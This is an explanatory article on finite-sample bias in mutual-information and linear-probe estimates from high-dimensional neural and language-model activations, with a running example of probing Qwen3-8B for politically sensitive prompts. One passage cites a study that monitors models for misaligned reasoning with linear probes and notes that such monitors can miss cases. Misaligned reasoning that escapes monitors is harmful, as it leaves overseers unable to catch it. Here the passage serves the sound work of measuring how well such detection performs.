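# Finite-sample bias in information and decoding estimates from high-dimensional activations

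## What is being estimated, and when samples are too few

Finite-sample bias is a systematic error in a statistic computed from too little data. It affects measurements of how strongly the activity of a brain or an artificial neural network depends on a label, such as the picture an animal saw or the subject of a prompt. Researchers usually measure this dependence in one of two ways. Some train a classifier to predict the label from the activity and count how often it is right. Others estimate the mutual information between label and activity, which captures every kind of statistical dependence. When the activity has many dimensions and the samples are few, both estimates can be far too high or too low, depending on the method, and averaging many equally small studies will not remove the error.

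### A running example: 48 prompts, 4,096 numbers each

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) studied political censorship in language models. One part of the study used 24 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Tiananmen, Tibet and Hong Kong, and 24 matched control prompts on other subjects. Frank fed each prompt to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and recorded a given layer's *activation* at the prompt's last token (a word or piece of a word). An activation is the vector of numbers that a network layer, or a recorded population of neurons, produces for one input. Here each activation has 4,096 numbers and is labeled sensitive or control. The number of samples, N, is therefore 48, and the number of dimensions, D, is 4,096.

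Frank then trained a *probe*, a classifier or regression that predicts a property from a network's activations. Neuroscientists call the same thing a decoder. This one is linear: it multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The weights come from the ridge regression formula

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X is the 48 × 4,096 table of activations, y the list of labels, I the identity matrix and λ a penalty, which Frank fixed at 1, that discourages large weights. Why restrict the probe to weighted sums? *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which probes language models for invented references, gives the usual reason: success with a linear probe supports a stronger claim than success with a flexible one. The property is then present in the activations in such a way that a flat boundary separates the two classes.

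### Entropy and mutual information

The *entropy* of a variable measures how uncertain its value is. If the variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

in bits. A fair coin has two outcomes of probability ½, so its entropy is ½·log₂2 + ½·log₂2 = 1 bit, the answer to one yes/no question. The label in the running example, with 24 prompts on each side, also has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has none.

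*Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))].

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy left in X once Y is known. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) illustrates it with two linked coins. Each coin alone is fair, but the pair lands heads-heads 40% of the time, tails-tails 40%, and in each of the two mixed combinations 10%. Before either coin is seen, the first has 1 bit of entropy. Someone who sees the second coin can guess the first correctly 80% of the time, so the remaining entropy is 0.8·log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2·log₂(1/0.2), or about 0.72 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.28 bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

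Mutual information is symmetric and is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It can never exceed the entropy of either variable, so an activation vector of 4,096 numbers can carry at most 1 bit about a yes/no label.

### Four tosses of two unrelated coins

All of this assumes known probabilities. An experimenter has only counts, and the obvious thing to do is put the observed frequencies into the formula as if they were the true probabilities. That gives a *plug-in estimate*. (The name also covers formulas that take means or covariances instead of frequencies.)

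The true mutual information between two independent fair coins is zero. If both are tossed four times, there are 256 equally likely sequences of paired results, few enough to list, and the plug-in estimate takes one of five values.

| What the four tosses look like | Sequences, out of 256 | Plug-in estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One coin never changes, or each of the four combinations turns up once | 84 | 0 |
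| Both coins split 3–1, with the odd results on different tosses | 48 | 0.12 |
| One coin splits 2–2 and the other 3–1 | 96 | 0.31 |
| Both coins split 3–1, with the odd results on the same toss | 16 | 0.81 |
| Both coins split 2–2 and always agree, or always disagree | 12 | 1.00 |

The average over all 256 is 0.237 bits. That is the *bias* of the estimate: the difference between its average over repeated samples and the true value. *Scatter* is a separate matter, namely how far single estimates stray from their own average, and here its standard deviation is about 0.27 bits. More repetitions help only with the scatter. If a thousand laboratories each tossed the coins four times and averaged their thousand estimates, they would agree very precisely on a figure near 0.237. (Had they pooled the 4,000 tosses first and computed one estimate, they would have come out very close to zero.)

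Timme and Lapish explain the bias when the true information is zero. Noise in the frequencies moves the estimate away from zero, and since information cannot be negative, the estimate can only move up. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, give a more general reason. Mutual information is a nonlinear function of the probabilities, so even frequencies that are right on average give a biased estimate. They also consider bias a more serious problem than scatter in most cases, especially for continuous variables.

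Timme and Lapish know of no agreed standard for how many observations are enough. They treat having more observations than joint states as the bare minimum, and report an informal preference among researchers for over ten per state. The two coins have four joint states, so about forty tosses would be enough. The 48 prompts fall far short by either measure. Even if an analyst reduces each of the 4,096 numbers to "high" or "low", there are 2 to the power 4,096 possible activations, a figure with 1,234 digits. The problem starts with far fewer states than that. Golomb, Hertz and colleagues (1997), in *How Well Can We Estimate the Information Carried in Neuronal Responses*, point out that the samples would have to spread evenly over the bins to give an estimate of zero, which is impossible when there are more bins than samples.

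Without any simplification, the plug-in estimate does not depend on the data. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, describe this for continuous neural responses. No two responses are exactly the same, so each response in the sample identifies its own stimulus, and the formula returns the entropy of the stimulus set. For the 48 prompts, that is 1 bit, the largest possible value, and it would still be 1 bit if the 24 "sensitive" labels were assigned at random.

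### Training accuracy and held-out accuracy

Probes have a similar problem. *Training accuracy* is the share of correct predictions on the samples used to fit the probe, and *held-out accuracy* is the share on samples kept out of the fitting. A probe can reach high training accuracy by finding a regularity that holds for activations in general or by fitting chance patterns in the training samples, but only the regularity will help it predict new samples.

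With only 48 prompts, setting some aside for testing leaves few for fitting the probe, so *cross-validation* uses every prompt for both. In a six-fold version, the researcher divides the prompts into six groups of eight, each with four sensitive prompts and four controls, fits a probe on five groups and tests it on the sixth. The researcher repeats this until every group has been the test set, then averages the six accuracies. Each prompt is used for testing once, on a probe fitted without it. However, each probe learns from 40 prompts instead of 48. With only 48 test predictions, the accuracy also varies by chance, even when the estimate is unbiased. A classifier that guessed by tossing a coin would have an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

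Held-out accuracy also depends on which samples the researcher holds out. If prompts about Tibet are in both the training and test groups, a probe can classify the test prompts correctly by picking up on vocabulary about Tibet rather than political sensitivity in general. Frank therefore also held out one whole topic at a time, training the probe on five topics and testing it on the sixth. The resulting accuracy measures how well the probe generalizes to a new topic, not just to new prompts on familiar topics.

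### What a decoder's score implies about information

A probe computes its prediction from the activation, so the prediction cannot contain more information about the label than the activation does. This is the data-processing inequality, I(label; prediction) ≤ I(label; activation). The probe's performance therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activation contains about the label.

Let one of the linked coins stand for the label and the other for the prediction of a probe that is right 80% of the time, with both kinds of error equally common. The table of probabilities is the same as before, so the prediction carries 0.28 bits about the label, and the activation must carry at least that much. This bound depends on the probe's true accuracy on new inputs, which training accuracy does not establish. Accuracy on a few held-out inputs estimates it, but only to within sampling error.

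The gap between the two sides can be wide. A yes-or-no output discards the classifier's confidence. When there are many possible labels, an activation may rule out some without determining which of the rest is right, and a decoder that outputs only its best guess discards that information too. A linear probe misses still more. Suppose the label is "yes" exactly when two units are both high or both low, and all four combinations are equally common. Together the units determine the label and so carry 1 bit about it, but no linear probe can classify more than three of the four combinations correctly. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that information is absent. Mutual information, on the other hand, includes dependence that no later layer or downstream neuron may be able to use.

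### Samples against dimensions

In Frank's set-up, 48 samples are too few because each prompt has 4,096 measurements, which makes N/D about 0.012. With only two measurements per prompt, a linear probe would have two weights and a threshold to set, and 48 samples would be enough to estimate them fairly well.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, trained a linear probe on activations of Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model, to predict how the model would respond to pressure in a prompt. The probe had 100 examples, 52 more than Frank's, but it also had more inputs (8,192), so the ratio of examples to inputs is again about 0.012. Jalal-Kamali notes that such a probe fits its training data perfectly with or without a signal, and therefore relies on five-fold cross-validation.

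Information estimates have a similar problem. If activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, an analyst can compute information from their covariances, which describe how each pair of units varies together. For 4,096 units, there are 8,390,656 separate variances and covariances to estimate. Forty-eight activations supply only 196,608 numbers, and the covariance matrix computed from them shows zero variance in all but 47 of the 4,096 directions. Abdelaleem and colleagues call data *undersampled* when N is comparable to D or smaller, and say that correlation matrices become reliable only when D/N is far below one. Methods that assume no particular shape for the distribution need far more samples. The same authors argue that if each dimension has a range A and the distribution has detail down to a scale a, the number of samples must greatly exceed A/a raised to the power of the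 total number of dimensions. Even if A/a is only 2, ten dimensions require well over a thousand samples and twenty require well over a million.

That last argument does not hold for all data; if it did, it would rule out measuring information in any modern network. Abdelaleem and colleagues construct an example in which ten underlying variables, each copied fifty times, make up a vector of 500 numbers. D is 500, but ten of those numbers, one copy of each variable, determine the rest. The *latent dimension* is the number of underlying variables that carry the dependence, and it can be far smaller than D. In *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality*, Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) define it precisely as the size of the smallest compressed representation of the two variables that still preserves the mutual information between them. *Approximating mutual information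 of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (2024) also starts from the premise that a few underlying variables can carry the dependence, and applies it to variables with more than a thousand dimensions. If an estimator can find those few variables, N has to be large relative to their number, and D may have little effect on how many samples are needed.

Nobody knows the latent dimension of the political label in Qwen3-8B beforehand, and estimating it also takes samples. A low latent dimension doesn't make training accuracy more trustworthy either. As long as the remaining coordinates vary from prompt to prompt, a probe with 4,096 weights can fit many chance correlations between those coordinates and the label.

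### From cortical recordings to network layers

Panzeri and Treves trace the basic calculation of this bias to a 1955 paper by Miller. The problem became pressing in the 1990s, when neuroscientists wanted to know how many bits a neuron's firing carries about what an animal sees. Recordings from live mammals yield few trials, and Treves and Panzeri (1995), in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, described the resulting overestimate for such data. The error was sometimes as large as the information being measured. Panzeri and Treves thought this was why researchers had mostly approached questions about the neural code, such as its speed and efficiency, through qualitative theory rather than measurement.

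Those data sets had many samples per dimension by present standards. Golomb and colleagues used simulated neurons so that they would know the right answer. They considered 32 visual patterns, with 16 to 128 trials of each, and summarised each response in one to four numbers. With the fewest trials and the longest summary, they still had 512 samples for four dimensions, or 128 samples per dimension. The ratio in the running example is more than ten thousand times smaller.

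Layers with thousands of units are now common, but carefully matched prompts are still laborious to write. People also want to use probes, not just publish them. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), which looks for misaligned reasoning in models that reason in vectors instead of words, observes that monitoring a linear direction takes little enough compute to do while the model runs. Such a monitor would run only on new inputs, so its training accuracy doesn't indicate how many cases it would miss.

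## Theory: why information estimates come out too high

Four tosses of two unrelated coins give a spurious 0.237 bits of information on average because the information is computed from biased estimates of entropy. The same bias arises with any set of stimuli and responses.

### Plug-in entropy is too low

A graph of a coin's entropy against its probability of heads is an arch, with 0 bits at both ends and 1 bit in the middle. The observed frequency of heads varies around the true probability. Because the arch curves downward, errors that lower the entropy estimate outweigh, on average, any that raise it. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, which states that the average value of a *concave* (downward-curving) function is never more than its value at the average. For example, a fair coin tossed four times splits 2–2 in 6 of the 16 possible sequences, 3–1 in 8 and 4–0 in 2. The plug-in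 entropies, computed from these observed frequencies, are 1, 0.81 and 0 bits. Their average over the 16 sequences is 0.78 bits, while the true entropy is 1 bit.

Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, sets out a derivation that also gives the size of the shortfall. Let R be the number of possible responses, pᵢ the true probability of response i and fᵢ its observed frequency in N samples. In nats, the plug-in entropy Ĥ splits exactly into three parts:

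Ĥ = H + Σ (pᵢ − fᵢ) ln pᵢ − Σ fᵢ ln(fᵢ/pᵢ).

H is the true entropy. The middle sum averages to zero over repeated samples, because the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities on average. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The bias is therefore minus the average divergence, so it is never positive.

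When the frequencies are close to the probabilities, the divergence is about ½ Σ (fᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ. The average of (fᵢ − pᵢ)² is the variance of the frequency, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N. Response i thus adds (1 − pᵢ)/N to the sum, and all R responses together add (R − 1)/N. Half of that is the shortfall:

bias of Ĥ ≈ −(R − 1)/(2N) nats.

This is the Miller–Madow formula. It depends on the number of possible responses, not on their probabilities, because a response with a probability of one in a thousand adds about as much to the bias as one with a probability of one in ten. For the single coin tossed four times, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.125 nats (0.18 bits), slightly below the actual 0.22 bits.

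### From entropy to information

The information is the entropy of all the responses minus the average entropy of the responses to a single stimulus. Both terms come out too low, but the second has fewer samples behind it. Let S be the number of stimuli and Nₛ the number of trials with stimulus s. All N trials go into the first term, which is too low by (R − 1)/(2N). The entropy for stimulus s rests on Nₛ trials and is too low by (R − 1)/(2Nₛ). That stimulus has a weight of Nₛ/N in the average, so Nₛ cancels and each stimulus contributes (R − 1)/(2N), whether it had many trials or few. With S stimuli, the second term is too low by S(R − 1)/(2N). Subtracting too small a number gives too large a result:

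bias of Î ≈ [S(R − 1) − (R − 1)]/(2N) = (S − 1)(R − 1)/(2N) nats,

or (S − 1)(R − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. Treves and Panzeri obtained this correction term for neural recordings. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) reaches the same formula by writing the information as the entropy of the stimulus plus the entropy of the response minus the entropy of the pair. The pair has S × R possible values, so its entropy has the largest shortfall. With four tosses of two unrelated coins, each coin's entropy is 0.22 bits too low and the pair's is 0.68 bits too low. The information is therefore 0.68 − 0.44 = 0.24 bits too high.

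This assumes that every response is possible for every stimulus. Panzeri and Treves give a version without that assumption, in which Rₛ is the number of responses possible for stimulus s and R the number possible overall:

bias of Î ≈ [Σₛ Rₛ − R − (S − 1)]/(2N ln 2) bits.

This can be negative. Suppose the second coin always copies the first, so that the true information is 1 bit. Each side of the first coin now allows only one response, and for four tosses the formula gives −0.18 bits. The actual average estimate is 0.78 bits, which is too low by 0.22. Paninski corrects the claim, common in the literature, that plug-in information is biased upward for every distribution. He adds that the bias can be downward even when every combination is possible, if most of the probability falls on a few of them. The upward error is the usual one for weak or noisy dependence. (The numbers Rₛ are themselves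 unknown, which complicates any attempt to subtract the bias.)

### Two stimuli, 200 trials

Suppose an experimenter presents two stimuli 100 times each, so N = 200, and records each unit as "on" or "off". With k units there are 2^k possible patterns. The table assumes that all patterns are equally likely and that the units are unrelated to the stimulus, so the true information is zero in every row. It compares the formula with the actual average of the plug-in estimate, which follows from Paninski's exact expression for the expected plug-in entropy.

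| On/off units | Possible patterns, R | Bias formula (bits) | Actual average estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.69 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 14.77 | 0.98 |

With four units, the bias is a few hundredths of a bit, which matters little unless the true information is similarly small. With eight units that carry no information, the experimenter would typically report about 0.7 bits out of a possible 1. Reducing the bias for eight units to 0.01 bits would take about 18,400 trials, and each additional unit roughly doubles that number.

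The formula fails from about eight units on. With eight units it gives a bias of 0.92 bits when the real bias is 0.69, and with ten it gives a bias larger than the largest possible estimate. Its derivation assumes that observed frequencies are close to the true probabilities, but 100 trials spread over 256 patterns average only 0.39 trials per pattern. A pattern with a true probability of 0.004 therefore has an observed frequency of either zero or at least 0.01. Paninski also proves that a plug-in entropy never falls short by more than ln(1 + (R − 1)/N) nats. For one stimulus in the eight-unit case, the Miller–Madow formula gives a shortfall of 1.275 nats, which exceeds this limit of 1.267.

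Adding more terms to the approximation doesn't help much. Panzeri and Treves expanded the bias as a series in powers of 1/N, and the formula is the first term. They report that the later terms are either negligible or, when N is very small, grow so fast that the series is meaningless beyond its first term.

### When no response occurs twice

In the lower rows of the table, the estimate approaches 1 bit, the entropy of the stimulus. *Limitations to Estimating Mutual Information in Large Neural Populations* (Mölter and Goodhill, 2020) proves that this happens in large populations almost regardless of what the units do.

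Suppose all 200 trials produce different patterns. The plug-in entropy of the responses is then log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits. Each stimulus has 100 different patterns, so the entropy within each stimulus is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. The information estimate is the difference, exactly 1 bit. This result doesn't depend on how the response relates to the stimulus, so no correction that starts from this number alone can recover the true information.

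It doesn't take many units to make repeated patterns rare. Two trials have the same pattern only if they agree on every unit. If they agree on one unit with probability q, they agree on k independent units with probability q to the power k. For units that are on half the time, q is ½. Two hundred trials form 19,900 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is about five with 12 units and 0.02 with 20. Units that are on in only 5% of trials agree more often (q = 0.905), so it takes about 140 of them to bring the expected number down to 0.02.

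Few real populations consist entirely of independent noise, but Mölter and Goodhill assume only that for any two stimuli, there is a group of units that respond to neither and fluctuate independently with the same noise. If this group grows faster than the logarithm of the population size, the probability of even one repeated response falls faster than any power of the population size. An experimenter can't fix this by discarding the noisy units, because the group may differ between pairs of stimuli. A neuron that contributes only noise for two of the pictures may respond to a third.

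Real neurons rarely ignore a stimulus completely. Mölter and Goodhill acknowledge that their assumptions do not strictly hold, but argue that the effect persists in a weaker form. Strong correlations between units would also make repeats more common than the calculation above suggests. Raw activations never repeat, so the proof is hardly needed for them. It matters more when the analyst tries to fix the problem by reducing every number to "high" or "low", because such coarse bins restore repeats only if the analyst also uses fewer units.

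### Gaussian activations

Researchers can avoid counting patterns altogether by assuming that the activations follow a Gaussian distribution. Take two sets of units, such as two layers or two brain areas, with D₁ and D₂ dimensions. Their mutual information is

I = ½ ln( |Σ₁| |Σ₂| / |Σ₁₂| ) nats,

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the two sets, Σ₁₂ is the covariance matrix of all D₁ + D₂ units together, and the bars denote determinants.

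The bias of the plug-in estimate comes from the determinants. The determinant of a covariance matrix is the product of the first unit's variance, the variance left in the second unit after a linear prediction from the first, the variance left in the third after a prediction from the first two, and so on. In a finite sample, each prediction also fits some noise, so too little variance remains. For the kth unit, the loss is a fraction of about k/N. These losses add up in the logarithm, so the log determinant of a D-dimensional covariance matrix is too low by about D(D + 1)/(2N). Cai, Liang and Zhou (2013), in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix*, use an exact expression for this bias, which holds when D is smaller than N and does not depend on the true covariances.

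The joint determinant has the most dimensions and therefore the largest shortfall. Putting the three determinants into the formula for the information leaves

bias of Î ≈ D₁D₂/(2N) nats.

In both the Gaussian and counting formulas, the bias is the number of parameters needed to describe the dependence between the two sets of variables, divided by 2N. These are the D₁D₂ covariances linking the two sets in the Gaussian formula, and the (S − 1)(R − 1) free parameters linking stimulus and response in the counting formula. *A Bayesian alternative to mutual information for the hierarchical clustering* (2015) describes the Gaussian bias as additive and quadratic in the number of dimensions. "Additive" means the estimate is too high by the same amount whether the true information is zero or 20 nats.

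For two independent sets of 100 units, the exact expression gives the following averages, where the true answer is again zero.

| Samples, N | D₁D₂/(2N) (nats) | Actual average estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 400 | 12.5 | 17.1 |
| 250 | 20.0 | 36.8 |
| 201 | 24.9 | 70 |
| 200 | 25.0 | infinite |

Even 10,000 samples, a hundred for each unit in a set, leave an error of half a nat, while the estimate's standard deviation is only about 0.007 nats. The estimate becomes infinite once D₁ + D₂ reaches N, because some weighted sum of the first set of units then exactly matches a weighted sum of the second set in the sample, which counts as a perfect relationship in the formula. Two layers of 4,096 units each would need more than 8,192 samples for a finite estimate and about 84 million to bring the bias down to 0.1 nats.

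Because the exact bias depends only on N and the dimensions, an analyst with truly Gaussian data can subtract it, but the estimate still varies from sample to sample. Cai and colleagues prove that no estimator of the log determinant can have a worst-case mean squared error below about 2D/N, so the error does not vanish if D grows in proportion to N. Their theorem concerns entropy and does not imply an equally strong limit on information, because much of the error in the three determinants is shared and cancels. With 10,000 samples, the estimated entropy of all 200 units has a standard deviation of about 0.1 nats, roughly fourteen times that of the estimated information between the two sets.

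Neuroscientists apply these Gaussian formulas to large recordings. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, split the information that two brain areas carry about a stimulus into parts that are unique to one area, shared by both, or available only from the two together. They believed they were the first to raise the question of bias in such estimates. Because the parts add up to the total, a bias in the total must appear in at least one part.

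### No estimator works for every distribution

Common corrections to the plug-in formula do not remove its bias when samples are scarce. Paninski considered the three most common estimators of entropy: the plug-in estimate, the plug-in estimate plus the Miller–Madow term, and the jackknife, which extrapolates from estimates that each leave out one sample. All three converge to the true entropy if the number of samples, N, grows much faster than the number of possible responses, R. If N and R grow in proportion, the scatter vanishes but the bias does not, so conventional error bars shrink around a wrong value. When N is far smaller than R and all responses are equally likely, the plug-in entropy is too low by about ln(R/N) nats. The Miller–Madow term corrects only half a nat of this, and the jackknife one nat.

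His more general result is that if N grows only as R to the power 1 − α, for some α above zero, no estimator is guaranteed to converge on the true entropy or mutual information. Samples this sparse contain very few repeats. When N is near the square root of R, for example, some responses occur twice but almost none occur three times. The only useful information in the data is then the number of responses seen once and the number seen twice, and distributions with quite different entropies can produce the same two counts.

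The theorem rules out an estimator that works for *every* distribution, but one can work when the experimenter knows something about the distribution. For example, an experimenter recording 20 on/off units might know that all the possible patterns are equally likely, but not which patterns are possible. If all 1,048,576 patterns are possible, 5,000 trials will contain about 12 matching pairs. From the number of matches, the experimenter can estimate the number of possible patterns, and therefore the entropy, which is 20 bits, to within about half a bit. The plug-in estimate from the same trials cannot exceed log₂ 5,000, or 12.3 bits.

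The barrier lies below N = R. Paninski designed an estimator to keep the worst-case error small, and his computed bounds on that error kept falling as N and R grew in proportion. He conjectured that the estimator converges even when there are fewer samples than responses. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) cites a 2011 result by Valiant and Valiant that on the order of R/ln R samples are enough. This lowers the requirement, but 20 on/off units still need tens of thousands of samples, and 4,096 units need far more than any experiment could collect.

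### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

An experimenter might ask only for a safe minimum instead of an accurate estimate. A *distribution-free high-confidence lower bound* is a procedure that computes a number from N samples and, whatever the distribution, has at least a 99% probability of not exceeding the true information. McAllester and Stratos prove that with 50 or more samples, the number from any such procedure is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96%. For 10,000 samples, that limit is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. Guaranteeing 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

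Their proof constructs a low-entropy replacement for any high-entropy distribution. The replacement keeps the kN² most probable values, where k is a constant, and swaps the remaining tail for another kN² equally likely values. It has only 2kN² possible values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²). In a sample of N, a value from the tail will almost never occur twice under either distribution, so both produce the same patterns of repeats and an analyst cannot tell them apart. A valid procedure for finding a lower bound on entropy must give a small number for the replacement, so it also gives a small number for the original. Because information never exceeds entropy, a lower bound on information is also a lower bound on entropy, and the limit applies to both.

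A related argument applies to *neural estimators*, which train a network, called a critic, to tell true pairs of samples from mismatched ones. The mutual information is the divergence between the distribution of true pairs and that of mismatched pairs. Replacing, on average, one in N mismatched pairs with a true pair limits this divergence to at most ln N. But a sample of N pairs has at least a one-in-four chance of containing no replacements and so looking exactly like a sample of the original mismatched pairs. N samples therefore cannot reliably guarantee that the information exceeds ln N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) restates this limit for the case where the analyst has only samples of both kinds, and concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the information to be guaranteed. *Towards Diverse and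 Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) finds the same exponential growth in practice for estimators that maximise a lower bound.

The theorem does not restrict measurements of information about a yes/no label, because such a label has at most 0.69 nats of entropy and the limit of 2 ln N + 5 is already above 12 nats at 50 samples. A probe can even provide a distribution-free guarantee. If the two labels are equally common and the probe classifies 90 of 100 new inputs correctly, its true accuracy is at least 80% with 99% confidence, which guarantees the same 0.28 bits as in the example of the linked coins. The theorem becomes an obstacle when both variables can take many values, as with an image and a layer's activation, or two layers of a network, because the true information may then be hundreds of bits.

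Estimates that come without a guarantee can still exceed this limit, and McAllester and Stratos propose one. They fit one probability model to X alone and another to X given Y, then estimate the information as the difference in how well the two models predict the data. In their test, X and Y each had 128 Gaussian dimensions and the true information was 106.3 nats. Training took 3,000 steps with 128 new samples at each, or 384,000 in all. With that many samples, the limit on a guaranteed bound is about 31 nats. Their estimator returned 104.2 nats. Six neural estimators returned between 4.9 and 62 nats, and several were unstable.

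The test conditions were favorable because the model family matched the simple structure of the data, and McAllester and Stratos tuned every estimator's settings against the known answer. But the estimator did almost as well, at 104.2 nats, with a logistic distribution instead of the correct Gaussian. An analyst who knew the data were Gaussian could also have used the plug-in formula, whose bias with 384,000 samples is only 0.02 nats.

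Nobody knows the true value for real text. The same method gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English–German translation pairs. Randomly re-pairing the texts gave about −2.5 bits in both cases. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the method can err by a few bits. With 68,348 pairs of articles in the training set, a guaranteed bound can be no higher than about 39 bits. Accepting the 120-bit estimate therefore means assuming that the two language models fall short of the best possible prediction by about the same amount. Other assumptions can serve a similar purpose, and Abdelaleem and colleagues rely on a low latent dimension.

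## Theory: why decoding errs upward on training data and downward on new data

A probe's accuracy on new inputs, unlike its training accuracy, can guarantee that the activations contain some information about a yes/no label. With enough dimensions, a linear probe reaches 100% training accuracy on any labels, and a theorem from 1965 shows how many dimensions are enough.

### Counting the labelings a linear probe can fit

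There are 2^N ways to give N points one of two labels each. A labeling is *linearly separable* if some flat boundary has all the points with one label on one side and all the others on the other side. Thomas Cover's counting theorem gives the number of separable labelings for points in *general position*, which means that any D or fewer of them are linearly independent. Randomly placed points almost always meet this condition. The number is

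C(N, D) = 2 Σ (N − 1 choose i), with i running from 0 to D − 1.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time. Suppose a boundary already separates N points. If it can also pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the old labeling yields two new ones. If it can't, the old labeling yields only one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so C(N, D − 1) labelings are of the doubling kind, and

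C(N + 1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D − 1).

The formula follows from working back to a single point, which has two labelings. Cover and Efron trace the geometry to Steiner, who proved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826, and to Schläfli, who generalized them.

Dividing by 2^N gives the share of labelings that a probe can fit perfectly. It equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than D heads. For D = 4,096:

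- With 48 samples, 47 tosses cannot produce 4,096 heads. A probe can fit all 281 trillion labelings.
- With 8,192 samples, the probability is exactly one half.
- With 10,000 samples, about 5,000 heads are expected, and fewer than 4,096 has a probability of about 10⁻⁷³.

The fraction of labelings a probe can fit drops abruptly, from about 98% at 8,000 samples to about 1% at 8,400. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) therefore proposed 2D, or two samples per adjustable weight, as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

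These counts are for boundaries through the origin. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, note that a threshold acts as one extra dimension, so two units with a threshold can separate C(4, 3) = 14 of the 16 labelings of four points. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labelings where opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ, as in the case of two units that are "both high or both low".

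The theorem covers only perfect fits, but training accuracy stays inflated even with far too many samples for a perfect fit. If the labels are random and the activations Gaussian, an ordinary least-squares probe correctly classifies about Φ(√(D/(N − D))) of its own training samples, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 80% for 10,000 samples and 58% for 100,000.

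Cover's labels are unrelated to the points. *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (Kuchelmeister, 2024) derives the probability of separation for labels that depend on one direction in Gaussian data. With 48 prompts and 4,096 units, separation is certain in both cases, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the labels are related to the activations.

### New points that the training data leave undecided

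Cover also defined a new point as ambiguous if two boundaries that both separate the training set perfectly put it in different classes. With fewer samples than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. For random labels, almost all new points are ambiguous until N reaches about 2D, and beyond that the share is roughly D/(N − D). Even with ten samples per dimension, about one new point in nine is ambiguous.

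Perfect separation of the 48 training prompts therefore places no constraint on the label of a 49th. Cover deliberately left out two things that help in practice. Real classes form clusters, and training methods tend to put the boundary midway between them. Any accuracy on new prompts comes from these two things, so it depends on how well the training method can locate the clusters.

### Held-out accuracy for two Gaussian classes

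The simplest case can be solved explicitly. It has two equally common classes with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction, and their true means are a distance d apart. The probe's weights are the difference between the two sample means, and its threshold is halfway between those means.

Each sample mean is computed from N/2 samples, so in each dimension it has an error variance of 2/N, and the difference between the two means has an error variance of 4/N. Over D dimensions, the squared error adds up to 4D/N. The weight vector is the true difference plus this error, and its squared length is about d² + 4D/N.

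A new sample lies, on average, half the true difference from the midpoint. Multiplying by the weights gives an average score of d²/2 in the right direction. The sample's own noise adds scatter with a standard deviation equal to the length of the weight vector. The held-out accuracy is therefore

accuracy ≈ Φ( d² / (2√(d² + 4D/N)) ).

This leaves out the chance overlap between the error and the true difference, as well as the error in the midpoint. Both have little effect with a few dozen samples or more. As N grows, the accuracy rises to Φ(d/2), the best possible. *Intrinsic Dimensionality and Small Sample Properties of Classifiers* (Raudys, 1998) gives the same expression as a limit for large D and N, with N counted per class.

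The table uses d = 3, for which the best possible accuracy is 93%. Its last column covers the case where only 100 dimensions matter.

| Samples, N | Random labelings a probe can fit, D = 4,096 | Held-out accuracy, D = 4,096 | Held-out accuracy, 100 effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | all | 60% | 86% |
| 400 | all | 74% | 92% |
| 2,000 | all | 86% | 93% |
| 8,192 | half | 91% | 93% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 10⁷³ | 92% | 93% |

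With 48 training samples, the mean-difference probe has a training accuracy of essentially 100%, because each sample's own noise is part of the weights. This noise raises the sample's score by about 2D/N, or 171, compared with 4.5 from the real difference between the classes. On new samples only the 4.5 remains, against scatter of about 19, so held-out accuracy is 60%. A probe built from the true means would reach 93%. The mean-difference probe needs about 4,900 training samples to reach 90% held-out accuracy.

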